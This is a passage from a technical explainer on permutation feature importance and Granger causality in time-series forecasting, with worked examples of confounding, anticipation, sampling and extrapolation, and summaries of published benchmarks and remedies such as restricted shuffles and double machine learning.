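In the second case, $Y$ is persistent. Each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and the variance of $Y$ is 1. $X$ is a reading of $Y$ with an independent error of variance 0.25, so $Y$ causes $X$ and $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

An analyst forecasts the next $Y$ from the current $X$ alone. Their covariance is 0.9 and the variance of $X$ is 1.25, so the best forecast is $0.72X_t$, and the permutation importance of $X$ is $2 \times 0.72^2 \times 1.25 \approx 1.30$. If the current $Y$ is also an input, the best forecast becomes $0.9Y_t$. This forecast gives $X$ no weight, so its importance falls to zero.

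This is a good reason to include recent values of the target in any forecaster whose scores someone wants to interpret. But those values have to be up to date and accurate, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Other input besides $X_t$ | Weight on $X_t$ | Score of $X_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| Exact current value, $Y_t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Exact value from one step earlier, $Y_{t-1}$ | 0.39 | 0.38 |
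| A second reading of $Y_t$, with its own error of variance 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Statistical offices publish economic figures weeks after the period they cover, and most sensors have some error. In either case, an input that reflects the target without causing it keeps a clearly positive importance score.

Including the target's past can also hide a real cause. If a cold spell raised electricity prices two days ago and prices are persistent, yesterday's price already contains most of its effect. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* (2026), a study of day-ahead electricity prices in Texas, defines a "suppression ratio" as the share of an input's normalised permutation importance that disappears from one model to another. In the example above, adding the exact current $Y$ to the model gives $X$ a ratio of 1. A real cause that acted through yesterday's price could also have a ratio near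 1, so a high ratio doesn't show whether an input is a cause.

### Acting on an expected outcome

People often act before an event because they expect it. Shops order extra ice cream on Thursday when the forecast for Saturday is hot, so a model could predict Saturday's temperature from those orders. Saturday's heat did not cause Thursday's orders. The weather pattern that brought the heat also produced the forecast that the shops acted on, so the weather pattern is another common cause. This kind is particularly hard to deal with because few data sets record what people expected.

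Anticipation can even reverse the sign of a relationship. Suppose a dam operator foresees tomorrow's inflow $F$, measured from its average and with variance 1, and releases the same amount of water, $X = F$, today to make room. Each unit released lowers tomorrow's flood peak by 0.4, so the peak is $F - 0.4X = 0.6X$. The release predicts the peak perfectly and has a permutation importance of 0.72. The model's forecasts rise with the release, even though releasing more water would lower the peak.

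A model could reveal the true effect only if the operator's inflow forecast were an input and releases also varied for other reasons, such as maintenance. A linear model could then learn a coefficient of 1 on the forecast and −0.4 on the release.

### Data too coarse to show the order

Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$, with $Y_t = X_{t-1}$, and that $X$ takes a fresh random value at each step. If an analyst records both series only at every second step, the recorded data never include the value of $X$ that determined the recorded $Y$. The previous recorded $X$ does not help forecast $Y$, so its permutation importance is zero, although $X$ is the only cause of $Y$.

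If the steps are hours but the analyst uses daily averages, 23 of the 24 values of $X$ behind a day's average $Y$ come from the same day. Nearly all of the effect then looks simultaneous, so the order of the two series no longer helps identify the cause. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Thing Leads to Another* that such compression can make algorithms get the direction of a link wrong or misidentify the whole structure.

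Skipping steps can also produce a misleading graph. If $A$ affects $B$ one step later, $B$ affects $C$ one step after that, and none of the three is persistent, then $A$ predicts $C$ and $B$ predicts nothing in data sampled every second step.

Late reporting can reverse the recorded order of cause and effect. If the sensor for $X$ reports two steps late and the sensor for $Y$ reports immediately, the effect, $Y$, appears in the records one step before its cause, $X$. The recorded $Y$ would then be a perfect predictor of the recorded $X$.

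### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger built a formal definition on time order in 1969. One series **Granger-causes** another if its past improves the best prediction of the other beyond what the rest of the available data can give. In symbols, $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Y_t-\hat Y_t(\text{all past data})\big] \;<\; \mathrm{Var}\big[Y_t-\hat Y_t(\text{all past data except } X)\big],$$

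where $\hat Y_t(\cdot)$ is the best prediction from the data in brackets. "All past data" includes the past of $Y$ itself. To test this, analysts usually fit two linear models, one with lagged values of $X$ and one without, and check whether the extra coefficients differ from zero by more than chance.

The name "Granger causality" is misleading. Elvira calls the definition predictive and notes that it neither requires nor directly implies that changing one series would change the other. It is a form of leave-one-out importance in which the analyst removes every lag of the input $X$ at once and always keeps the target's past in the model. Permutation importance often scrambles one lag at a time and applies to any set of inputs, whether or not they include the target's past.

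| Example | Score of $X$ as the only input | Does $X$ Granger-cause $Y$? | Would changing $X$ change $Y$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock that reaches $X$ first | 2 | Yes | No |
| Noisy reading of a persistent $Y$ | 1.30 | No | No |

Granger's definition gets the second example right in both directions. The past of $X$ does not improve a forecast of $Y$ based on the exact past of $Y$, but the past of $Y$ does improve the forecast of $X$, reducing the error variance from about 0.55 to 0.44. In the first example, both Granger's definition and permutation importance fail because the common cause is not in the data.

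Many analysts use a pairwise Granger test, which includes only the two series being compared. It is more prone to false links than the full test because it ignores common causes, even when the data set contains them. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) suggests using both tests. The pairwise test shows whether two series are associated across time, and the full test shows whether they are still associated after accounting for the relevant histories. Interpreting the results causally still requires explicit assumptions about the graph.

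A true cause can fail Granger's test too. Butler and colleagues describe two series without any noise:

$$X_t = 3.9X_{t-1}(1-X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7Y_{t-1}(1-Y_{t-1}-0.2X_{t-1}).$$

$X$ affects $Y$ and not the reverse. But given two successive values of $Y$, we can solve the second equation for $X$ and then calculate every later value of both series. The past of $Y$ therefore predicts $Y$ perfectly, and $X$ adds nothing. Butler and colleagues conclude that a test would also wrongly report that $Y$ Granger-causes $X$. That can happen if the forecaster leaves out the past of $X$ or fits it badly. It can't happen under the full definition of Granger causality, because the past of $X$ already predicts $X$ exactly.

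### When an earlier input with a high score is a cause

The forecaster's argument works under certain conditions. If they all hold, the best forecast of the target depends only on its direct causes, at the lags at which they act, so an input with a positive score must be one of those causes.

- Every cause acts at least one recorded step before its effect.
- The data include every common cause, among them whatever people knew when they acted.
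- The recorded values are exact and carry the right times, and the model has enough lags.
- The relationships stay the same over the period.
- The model is close to the best possible forecast.
- For permutation importance, the data also cover the combinations of inputs that shuffling creates.

Reading a zero score as "no direct effect" also requires faithfulness, which excludes cases such as the noiseless pair above. Even then, the input could have an indirect effect through another input.

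The second condition is usually the hardest to defend, and no test on the recorded series alone can establish it in general. *CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding causes in time series, describes these methods as typically relying on untestable assumptions. A more powerful ensemble helps only with the fifth condition.

Some failures matter more than others. If $A$ affects $C$ only through an unrecorded $B$, a Granger test will indicate a direct link from $A$ to $C$. Elvira points out that $A$ does affect $C$ in this case, but not directly. This error would not mislead someone deciding whether to change $A$, whereas a hidden common cause could lead them to change something that has no effect.

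### Causal links from ensemble importance

*Time series causal relationships discovery through feature importance and ensemble models* (Castro, Mendes Júnior and colleagues, 2023) uses an ensemble forecaster to look for causal links. Its main application is oil fields, where engineers inject water or gas into some wells to push oil towards others and want to know which wells are connected.

Aleph trains a random forest or a boosted-tree model to predict a series from its own past, then adds the past of one candidate at a time. To test whether the improvement is real, it repeatedly shuffles the candidate's values and retrains the model. If the forecast is significantly better with the unshuffled values than with the shuffled ones, Aleph classifies the candidate as a cause and keeps it in the model. The ensemble's built-in importance scores then indicate the lag.

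Aleph retrains after each shuffle, so its test is closer to leave-one-out importance than to permutation importance. It is essentially a Granger test that uses trees instead of linear equations, which lets it detect curved relationships.

On a simulated system of ten series, the method found every true link for the two target series and no false ones. The system met the main conditions, since the data included all the causes and every effect came at least one step later. With fewer than 500 time points, it started to miss links.

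It did much worse on simulated weather data with measurement noise, where its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.62. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two linear methods scored 0.86 and 0.84 on the same data. Castro and colleagues explain that they had optimised their method for oil fields.

On a simulated oil field, the method found 74% of the connections that chemical tracers had confirmed and correctly rejected 90% of the other pairs. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because it first merges each well's measurements into one series and chooses the settings for that step by comparing the results with the known connections, where these are available. In a real Brazilian field, the method missed only one confirmed connection. Castro and colleagues did not calculate an error rate there, because a tracer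 that has not arrived does not prove that two wells are unconnected.

The oil results also provide no evidence about causal direction. The engineers had already supplied the direction by allowing only injection wells as candidate causes and only production wells as targets. The forecaster provided evidence about which pairs of wells are connected. Castro and colleagues place the work on the first rung of Pearl's "ladder of causation", which concerns association, although their procedure labels each link it accepts as causal.

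### Using later values as well

Granger tests use only past values to make predictions, but *Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks* (Carlin, Paull and colleagues, 2017) also uses future values. Its method predicts each protein's level at each time from the levels of all the other proteins at every recorded time. If an earlier or simultaneous value of protein $q$ helps to predict $p$, the method counts this as evidence that $q$ affects $p$. If a later value helps, it counts as evidence that $p$ affects $q$.

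The method tests both directions because causes can overlap. When $p$ has many regulators, the others may predict it so well that $q$ adds nothing, and a forward test misses the link. In the reverse regression, a later value of $p$ may still help predict $q$. The method also penalizes coefficients just enough to remove the target's own past values from the model, whereas a Granger test keeps them in.

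The method was part of the winning entry in a 2013 competition to map protein signalling in breast cancer cells. The data covered four cell lines, eight stimuli and only seven time points. The organisers judged each map by whether it predicted which proteins would respond to a drug whose data they had withheld.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Known interactions from the literature, alone | 0.783 |
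| Prophetic method with the literature | 0.785 |
| Prophetic method alone | 0.55 |
| Prophetic random forest alone, all data pooled | 0.722 |
| Prophetic random forest with the literature | 0.815 |

The winning score therefore came almost entirely from the literature. The random forest version, which extends a gene-network method called GENIE3, did much better, but Carlin and colleagues developed it after the competition. On yeast data and simulated gene networks, the original prophetic method was less accurate than its competitors.

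Time order helped somewhat, since accuracy fell when Carlin and colleagues stopped reversing the arrow for later values. But it did not settle most directions, because 176 of the 226 strongest links in the combined map also appeared in the opposite direction. Carlin and colleagues interpret these pairs as feedback, which is common in cells. However, the literature network has no directions, so averaging it with the prophetic results would raise both directions of a link in the ranking.

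Using later values does not prevent errors from hidden common causes. In the shock example, today's $X$ can be inferred exactly from tomorrow's $Y$, and under the prophetic rule this would be further evidence that $X$ affects $Y$.

### Recent tests

Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, simulated 1,190 factories that make products in batches. Each had a target, such as product quality, and 20 or 40 recorded variables, of which two or three on average were direct causes of the target. Ranking the variables by correlation put an effect of the target first in 33% of the factories. A pairwise Granger test, which uses time order, made this mistake in only 1%, so time order nearly eliminated it.

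Finding the causes was harder.

| Method | Direct cause ranked first | Variables selected | Share of selected that are direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | – | 13% |
| Correlation | 64% | 16.9 | 15% |
| Pairwise Granger test | 79% | 13.7 | 21% |
| PCMCI+ | 78% | 2.4 | 69% |

The Granger test's first choice was usually good, but its full list was little better than a random one. PCMCI+, which tests each link after accounting for other likely causes, produced much shorter and more accurate lists. Substantial sensor error reduced the accuracy of those lists from 79% to 47%, for the same reason that a noisy reading of $Y$ left $X$ with a positive score. Ziletti also counts indirect causes as errors. Most of the Granger test's wrong first choices were variables one step upstream of a direct cause, so changing them would still affect the target.

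Rivers provide real data with a known direction, because water flows downhill. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) uses five years of measurements from 666 stations in eastern Germany. On random groups of five connected stations, a linear Granger method had an average AUC of 0.80. CDMI, the closest of these methods to conditional importance, feeds synthetic stand-ins for an input to a deep forecaster and examines the forecaster's errors. It scored 0.78. The simple rule that smaller rivers flow into larger ones scored 0.75.

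When Stein and colleagues hid a station that fed several others, the three scores fell to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.66. All of these figures are somewhat too high, because they come from the settings that best recovered the known answer. The assumption of a fixed lag also fails for rivers, since water travels faster when there is more of it.

Stronger hidden causes lead to more errors. *Directed Brain--Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026) simulated a person whose hidden level of arousal drives both heart rate and skin conductance. The paper's own Granger variants reported a false link from heart rate to skin conductance in 88–100% of runs. Established methods did so less often, in 12.5–75% of runs, partly because they report fewer links of any kind. One of them, LPCMCI, reported the false link in 62.5% of runs even though it is designed to allow for hidden common causes. *Learning Granger Causality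 under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) found that every method it tested, including the one it proposes for handling hidden common causes, did worse on simulated industrial data with such causes.

Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster learns causal structure as a by-product of learning to predict. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, do. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) started with a similar hope for another type of network but abandoned that hope after adding controls. They read the links from the trained network's weights instead of shuffling its inputs. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulated system with known links, this method had an AUC of 0.72, against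 0.98 for a pairwise Granger test. Lorenz-96 is a favourable case for Granger tests because all of its variables are in the data.

The same experiments show that a method can easily score well on a benchmark by detecting association instead of causation. In climate data, Lade and colleagues first counted links in both directions between El Niño sea temperatures and an air-pressure index as causal, and the Granger test ranked first of six methods. The two series are one physical signal with opposite signs, so each predicts the other almost automatically. When the researchers removed those two links from the answer key, the Granger test dropped to last place.

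## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that produces the outcomes, so they can calculate what an input's score should be and see how far off the estimate is. This check is impossible for most data because nobody knows the rule.

Even in a simulation, a score can be judged right or wrong only as a measure of a stated quantity. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the target is $ZW$ plus noise, and $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables. A third input, $Q$, has a correlation of $\rho$ with $Z$, but the rule for the target does not use it. The first two rows below are results from that paper, and the third shows permutation importance for the best model, $ZW$.

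| Quantity | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in error from using the input on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in error from adding it to the other two | $1-\rho^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but they use different definitions. An analyst who compares an estimate from one row with the true value from another will find an apparent error caused only by that mismatch.

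Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also split the real error into two parts. The first is the error in the fitted model, whose importances may differ from those of the best possible model. The second comes from measuring the fitted model's importances on a limited number of test cases. More shuffles and test cases reduce only the second. Extrapolation, the subject of the best-known simulations of permutation importance, is part of the first.

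### Ten inputs, two of them correlated

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou built the test in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* on a simple linear rule:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon .$$

Every input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent, except that $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be correlated through a Gaussian copula, which means drawing two correlated normal variables and converting each to its percentile.

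Each input has a variance of 1/12, so the linear formula gives true permutation scores of 0.375 for $x_{10}$, 0.24 for $x_9$ and 0.167 for each of the first five inputs. $x_1$ and $x_2$ should therefore have the same score as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, however strongly $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated.

The detailed ranks here come from an earlier draft, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). In the 2021 version, which uses the same rule, correlated inputs also score too high, and the excess grows with the correlation.

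Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on simulated data sets of 2,000 cases. When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose true score is 44% higher.

More data removed the distortion caused by weak correlations but only reduced the distortion caused by strong ones. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should tie with $x_8$ at an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. With strong correlations, the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell as the data sets grew but stayed at 5 or above, even with 5,000 cases.

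An error like this can make a forecaster less accurate if the analyst uses the scores to choose inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* points out that repeatedly dropping the lowest-ranked input could keep both members of a correlated pair and remove a stronger predictor, even though either member alone would provide most of the pair's predictive information.

### How an irrelevant input gains importance

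Hooker and Mentch simulated two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9. The target was $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no influence on it. The 200 training cases lay close to the diagonal of a square, where both inputs are low or both are high. Shuffling $x_2$ scattered the cases over the whole square, including two corners that contained almost no training data.

Suppose a forest has two trees and the inputs are almost equal. The first tree splits at $x_1=0.5$. The second splits at $x_2=0.5$, because a random forest tries only some of the inputs at each split and $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$. Both trees predict about 0.25 below the split and 0.75 above it.

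When both inputs are 0.1, both trees predict 0.25. If shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9, the second tree's prediction rises to 0.75 and the forest's average rises to 0.5. The outcome is still about 0.1, so the squared error grows from 0.02 to 0.16. This increase in error gives $x_2$ a positive score although it has no influence on the target.

On real cases the second tree is harmless, since a high $x_2$ goes with a high $x_1$. But every tree also makes predictions for the empty corners, and there it can only average the outcomes of training cases near the diagonal. Half the trees may in effect use cases from one end of the diagonal, and the other half may use cases from the other end.

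Neural networks make a different kind of error. Networks trained on different samples from the same rule gave widely different predictions away from the training data, and this variation alone raises the error after a variable is shuffled.

Shuffling did not distort the linear models' scores because the true rule was linear, so the line they had learned was also correct in the empty corners. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeated the ten-input test with networks that fitted almost perfectly, with a mean squared error equal to the variance of the noise. Their scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to the correct 0.167, unlike those of the earlier networks. The forests had twelve times as much error, and their scores for the two inputs were too high. How much shuffling distorts the scores therefore depends on what the model has learned to predict where there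 are no data.

### A test for unreliable scores

An analyst with real data doesn't know the correct scores but can check how far a shuffle moves cases from the training data. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) turns this check into a statistical test for random forests.

A tree's prediction for a case is an average over the training cases in the same leaf. TRIP measures the average distance from a shuffled case to those training cases, across all the trees. Some distance is normal even for an independent input, so the analyst adds a column of random numbers before training as a baseline. The test compares the distances after shuffling the real input with those after shuffling the baseline. To get a p-value, it randomly swaps the "real" and "baseline" labels within each case many times and counts how often the difference is as extreme as the observed one.

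Foote and Krizanc tested it on four simulated designs, each with eight inputs and 500 cases. Strongly correlated inputs had a correlation of 0.75.

- **One correlated pair.** The p-values for the pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the six independent inputs, the medians were well above 0.5.
- **A sine and a cosine of the same random angle.** These two inputs are uncorrelated, but each nearly determines the other. Their permutation scores were again much higher than their conditional ones, and the test flagged them.
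- **Two blocks of three correlated inputs, and two independent inputs.** Permutation importance ranked the two independent inputs last, while conditional importance ranked them first. The p-values were low for the six correlated inputs and had medians above 0.75 for the other two.
- **The same, but with a correlation of 0.25 in one block.** For the weakly correlated inputs, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7 or slightly higher, and the scores were only a little inflated.

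Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the true answer, which makes the permutation scores look worse than they are. Even with no extrapolation error, a perfect linear model would give each input in the correlated pair a permutation score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.88. The third design is better evidence because its true permutation scores are all 2, so a forest that ranks the independent inputs last is wrong by either standard.

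The test breaks down when there are many inputs, because the distances between cases all become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 inputs, the p-values of dependent inputs rose towards those of independent ones, and other distance measures did not prevent this.

As a workaround, Foote and Krizanc first combine the inputs into a few components, keeping the group of inputs behind each component as separate as possible. This worked on simulated data with 150 inputs in six blocks. On prostate cancer data, they reduced 630 genes to seven components. Three of these still showed signs of extrapolation, though 34 test cases were too few for a clear result. The method also scores groups of genes instead of single genes.

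### Restricting the shuffle

Another approach is to avoid creating bad combinations rather than detect them afterward. One method predicts an input from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions, but it can still produce impossible values, such as a percentage above 100. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* uses two conversions to prevent such values.

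1. Replace each value of every input by its percentile, and each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
2. Predict the input's normal score from the scores of the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors and add them back.
4. Convert the new scores to percentiles, and the percentiles to values on the original scale.

The last step always returns a value within the observed range. If a Gaussian copula describes the relationships between the inputs, the new cases have exactly the same joint distribution as the real ones. A second version replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the inputs' relationships with one another but add no information about the target.

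On the ten-input test, both versions worked well for the linear models and neural networks. Forest scores also moved towards the correct values but varied more. The correct values differ here because a restricted shuffle measures only an input's unique information.

| True score at a correlation of 0.9 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_7$ | $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation importance | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
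| Conditional importance | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.395 |

Two inputs with coefficients of 1 now rank below one with a coefficient of 0.5. (The scores of the independent inputs should be the same in both rows. The published conditional values are all about 5% higher, which looks like a difference in scaling.)

The effect on real data can be far larger. On the Boston house price data, a linear regression with interaction terms accounted for about 92% of the variation in test data. Its most important input under ordinary shuffling was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so after the shuffle the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every house. With the restricted shuffle, the input's score fell to 0.72.

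Here the random forest was the least affected of the three models, although it had been the most affected in the simulation. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data, so they can't leave the observed range, whereas a model that includes products of two inputs can make enormous predictions. SHAP also combines values from different cases and was no safer. Its explanation for one house worth \$8,800 used predictions as low as minus \$1 million.

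The knockoff version reduced the zoning score only to 54, far above 0.72. The guarantee requires a Gaussian copula, which the sine and cosine in the TRIP simulations do not have. For any given cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its best prediction is zero and the prediction error is the sine itself. Shuffling the errors is then the same as shuffling the sine without restriction.

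### Which answer the remedies should aim for

Researchers also disagree about whether the lower scores are an improvement. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider understating an important input as serious a problem as extrapolating. In a linear model, the conditional scores of two correlated inputs fall toward zero as their correlation approaches 1, so a third input with a tiny coefficient can outrank both. Yet the two correlated inputs may both matter a great deal if someone later controls them separately, for example in a factory.

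Their own measure makes small changes to an input near real cases and adds up the model's responses, so it doesn't extrapolate far or lower an input's score for sharing information with other inputs. In their experiments, it agreed with permutation importance when inputs were mildly correlated and was more reliable when they were strongly correlated.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* also tests two other measures based on small changes. One gave values far from the truth. The other gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same score as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which is correct for someone interested in the coefficients but wrong for someone interested in unique information.

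Retraining the model also avoids forecasting from combinations of inputs that are absent from the data, and in Hooker and Mentch's simulations it ranked the inputs about the same as conditional importance did. But *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* warns that when the data contain little signal, retraining with a column of pure noise can improve the forecasts. It therefore recommends replacing the input with values plausible given the other inputs and then retraining.

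### Customers who report bugs

These simulations all test how well a score measures predictive value. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues instead simulated a business that wants to know what to change. They generated 10,000 customers, some of whom renewed a subscription, and trained a boosted-tree model to predict renewal from eight inputs. The model did not receive two other simulated variables, how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs each one encountered.

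Dillon and colleagues examined the model with SHAP, not permutation importance. SHAP can show whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. The top three inputs by SHAP were the discount, advertising and bug reports. Because Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation's rule, they could also change each input, rerun the simulation and see what happened to renewals.

| Input | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect of changing it |
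|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly |
| Advertising | Raises it | None |
| Bug reports | Raise it | None |
| Regional economy | Raises it | Raises it |

Bug reports are a sign of a keen customer. People who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they report a larger share of them. They are also more likely to renew. Encountering a bug lowers the chance of renewal slightly, but far too little to offset the effect of greater need.

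Discounts look harmful because the simulated sales staff give the largest ones to the customers with the least need. Need is a score with a standard deviation of about 1. A customer with a need of $-1$ gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a need of 1 gets 19%. That difference in need directly multiplies the odds of renewal by about 12, while the smaller discount lowers them by only 4%. The model's inputs include the discount but not need, so it associates smaller discounts with renewal.

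**Advertising** involves no hidden variable. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have a recent upgrade, and both heavy use and recent upgrades raise renewals. The model had all three inputs and could have predicted renewals without advertising. But its training favoured simple trees, and one split on advertising can capture much of the information in separate splits on usage and upgrades.

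The model estimated the economy's effect correctly because the economy was unrelated to every other variable in the simulation, recorded or not. It underestimated the effect of sales calls, which raise renewals partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. The model attributed much of that effect to the interactions. A model with sales calls as its only input came closer to their full effect.

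### What double machine learning recovers

**Double machine learning** is a method for estimating a causal effect when the data include all the common causes. To estimate the effect of advertising, Dillon and colleagues trained one model to predict advertising from the other inputs and another to predict renewal from the same inputs. They then checked whether the unpredicted part of advertising was related to the unpredicted part of renewal. In the simplest version, the estimate is

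$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i\,\tilde y_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^{\,2}},$$

where $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ are the errors of the two models for customer $i$. If heavy users see more advertising and also renew more, the two models remove both patterns before the comparison.

The method correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). The customer's need did not confound the result, because it influences advertising only through monthly usage, which the company records. But the test was not demanding, because once usage and upgrades are known, advertising varies only by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. With so little variation, the method might also have missed a modest real effect.

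The method failed for discounts, giving a large negative estimate when the true effect is slightly positive. The recorded inputs can't fully predict a customer's need, so the unpredicted parts of both the discount and renewal still reflect need.

The estimate also depends on which inputs the analyst adjusts for. If the analyst adjusts for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls, the estimate leaves out the part of the effect that works through them. The analyst needs the causal graph to know which inputs to adjust for, and Dillon and colleagues had it because they wrote the simulation. To estimate the effect of discounts, they would have to measure need or have some randomness in who gets a discount.

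Permutation importance might rank the eight inputs differently from SHAP. It has the same causal problem, however, because it also depends only on the trained model and the joint distribution of the data. If the model relies on bug reports to recognise keen customers, scrambling the bug-report values will make its predictions worse.

Permutation importance would give even less warning. In the SHAP results, bug reports seemed to raise renewals and discounts seemed to lower them, which is odd enough to make an analyst suspicious. A permutation score doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, so the analyst would see only that both matter. Neither method's result for advertising would look suspicious, because advertising is expected to raise renewals.

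### Two separate errors

Both ordinary and restricted shuffles can give misleading scores for advertising in this simulation. Advertising spending is high only for customers with a recent upgrade, so an ordinary shuffle pairs high spending with old upgrades, a combination that never occurs in the simulation. A restricted shuffle would avoid this combination, but it would also reduce advertising's score to almost nothing, because usage and upgrades nearly determine the spending.

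That apparent causal success would be misleading, because the same shuffle would also shrink the score of sales calls, which do raise renewals. Their score would shrink because the number of interactions nearly determines the number of calls. Bug reports and discounts would keep clearly positive scores because each contains information about the customer's need that the other recorded inputs lack. Even a perfect measure of unique information should therefore count them as important.

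Permutation scores can also be wrong for inputs that are true causes. In *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) simulated a target that depended on nine of 54 inputs, with no hidden common causes. They kept the true permutation scores the same in three scenarios. In the first, all the inputs were independent. In the second, two had a correlation of 0.9, and in the third, five inputs together almost determined another. When correlations were high, the estimated scores were biased because the models extrapolated badly.

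Khan and colleagues also prove that a permutation score can measure an average squared causal effect under the conditions described earlier. They point out that the score can then reveal effects that cancel on average. One of their inputs raises the target by 2 per unit in half the cases and lowers it by 2 per unit in the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its true score is 8, the same as for an input that always lowers the target by 2 per unit.

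Extrapolation violates two of those conditions: that the model is accurate and that the data cover the necessary combinations of inputs. A better model or a more careful shuffle can help meet these two conditions, but neither can correct for a common cause that nobody recorded.

The earlier example with only $X$ and $Y$ has no extrapolation error, because shuffling the only input can't create an impossible combination of inputs. The importance score is still the same under all three causal graphs.

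## Permutation importance in working forecasters

Researchers who use permutation importance on working forecasters have no known correct ranking of the variables to compare theirs with, so they have to judge it by how they shuffled the data, whether the ranking repeats, and what else they know about the subject. Most of these forecasters use time series, which researchers can shuffle in several ways.

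### Ways to shuffle a time series

For each case, a forecaster often receives the recent history of every input, such as a patient's last 48 hourly heart-rate readings. An analyst can choose which part of that history to swap between cases. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) compares several of these choices.

- **Single time steps.** The analyst swaps the reading for one hour between patients. The rest of the history stays the same, so the altered series can contain sudden jumps.
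- **Windows.** A run of consecutive readings moves together. The pattern inside the window survives, and jumps occur only at its edges.
- **Whole series.** The patient receives another patient's entire heart-rate history. This preserves everything within the series but breaks its link with the outcome and with the patient's other inputs.
- **Order within a window.** The readings stay with the same patient but change places. Their average and extremes survive, but any trend disappears.
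- **Groups of inputs.** Several related series come from the same other patient, so their relationships with one another survive.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two models use the temperatures of the last two days, which each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. One model forecasts from their average and the other from the change between them, and both fit their targets perfectly.

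| What the analyst shuffles | Score if the model uses the average | Score if the model uses the change |
|---|---|---|
| One day's temperature | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both days, taken together from one other case | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Both days, each from a different case | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| The order of the two days | 0 | 0.4 |

In the model that uses the average, shuffling one day does little damage because the other day still keeps the forecast near the truth. The two single-day scores add up to 1, about half the score for shuffling both days together. In the model that uses the change, shuffling one day does a lot of damage because it creates temperature jumps far larger than any in the data. Shuffling both days together keeps the changes realistic, and the score falls to a fifth of the single-day score.

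Single-step scores become harder to interpret as histories grow longer. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables, or 336 values in total. Most of these values have a close substitute an hour earlier or later, and the paper finds that removing values one at a time understates the importance of information that several values share.

Sood and Craven's method first tests whether an input's whole series matters. If it does, the method searches for the shortest window that accounts for nearly all of the effect, then tests whether the order of values within that window matters. On 100 simulated data sets, each with ten inputs, five of them relevant, the method found 93% of the relevant inputs, and 4% of the inputs it selected were false discoveries. Shuffling single time steps found 84%, with 16% false discoveries. The comparison somewhat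 favours Sood and Craven's method, because each relevant input in the simulation acted through one continuous window, which is what the method looks for.

The source of the replacement series also matters. If a January case receives a temperature history from July, the shuffle destroys information about both the season and that particular day. Taking replacements only from other Januaries would preserve the seasonal information, so the score would measure only what the series adds beyond the season.

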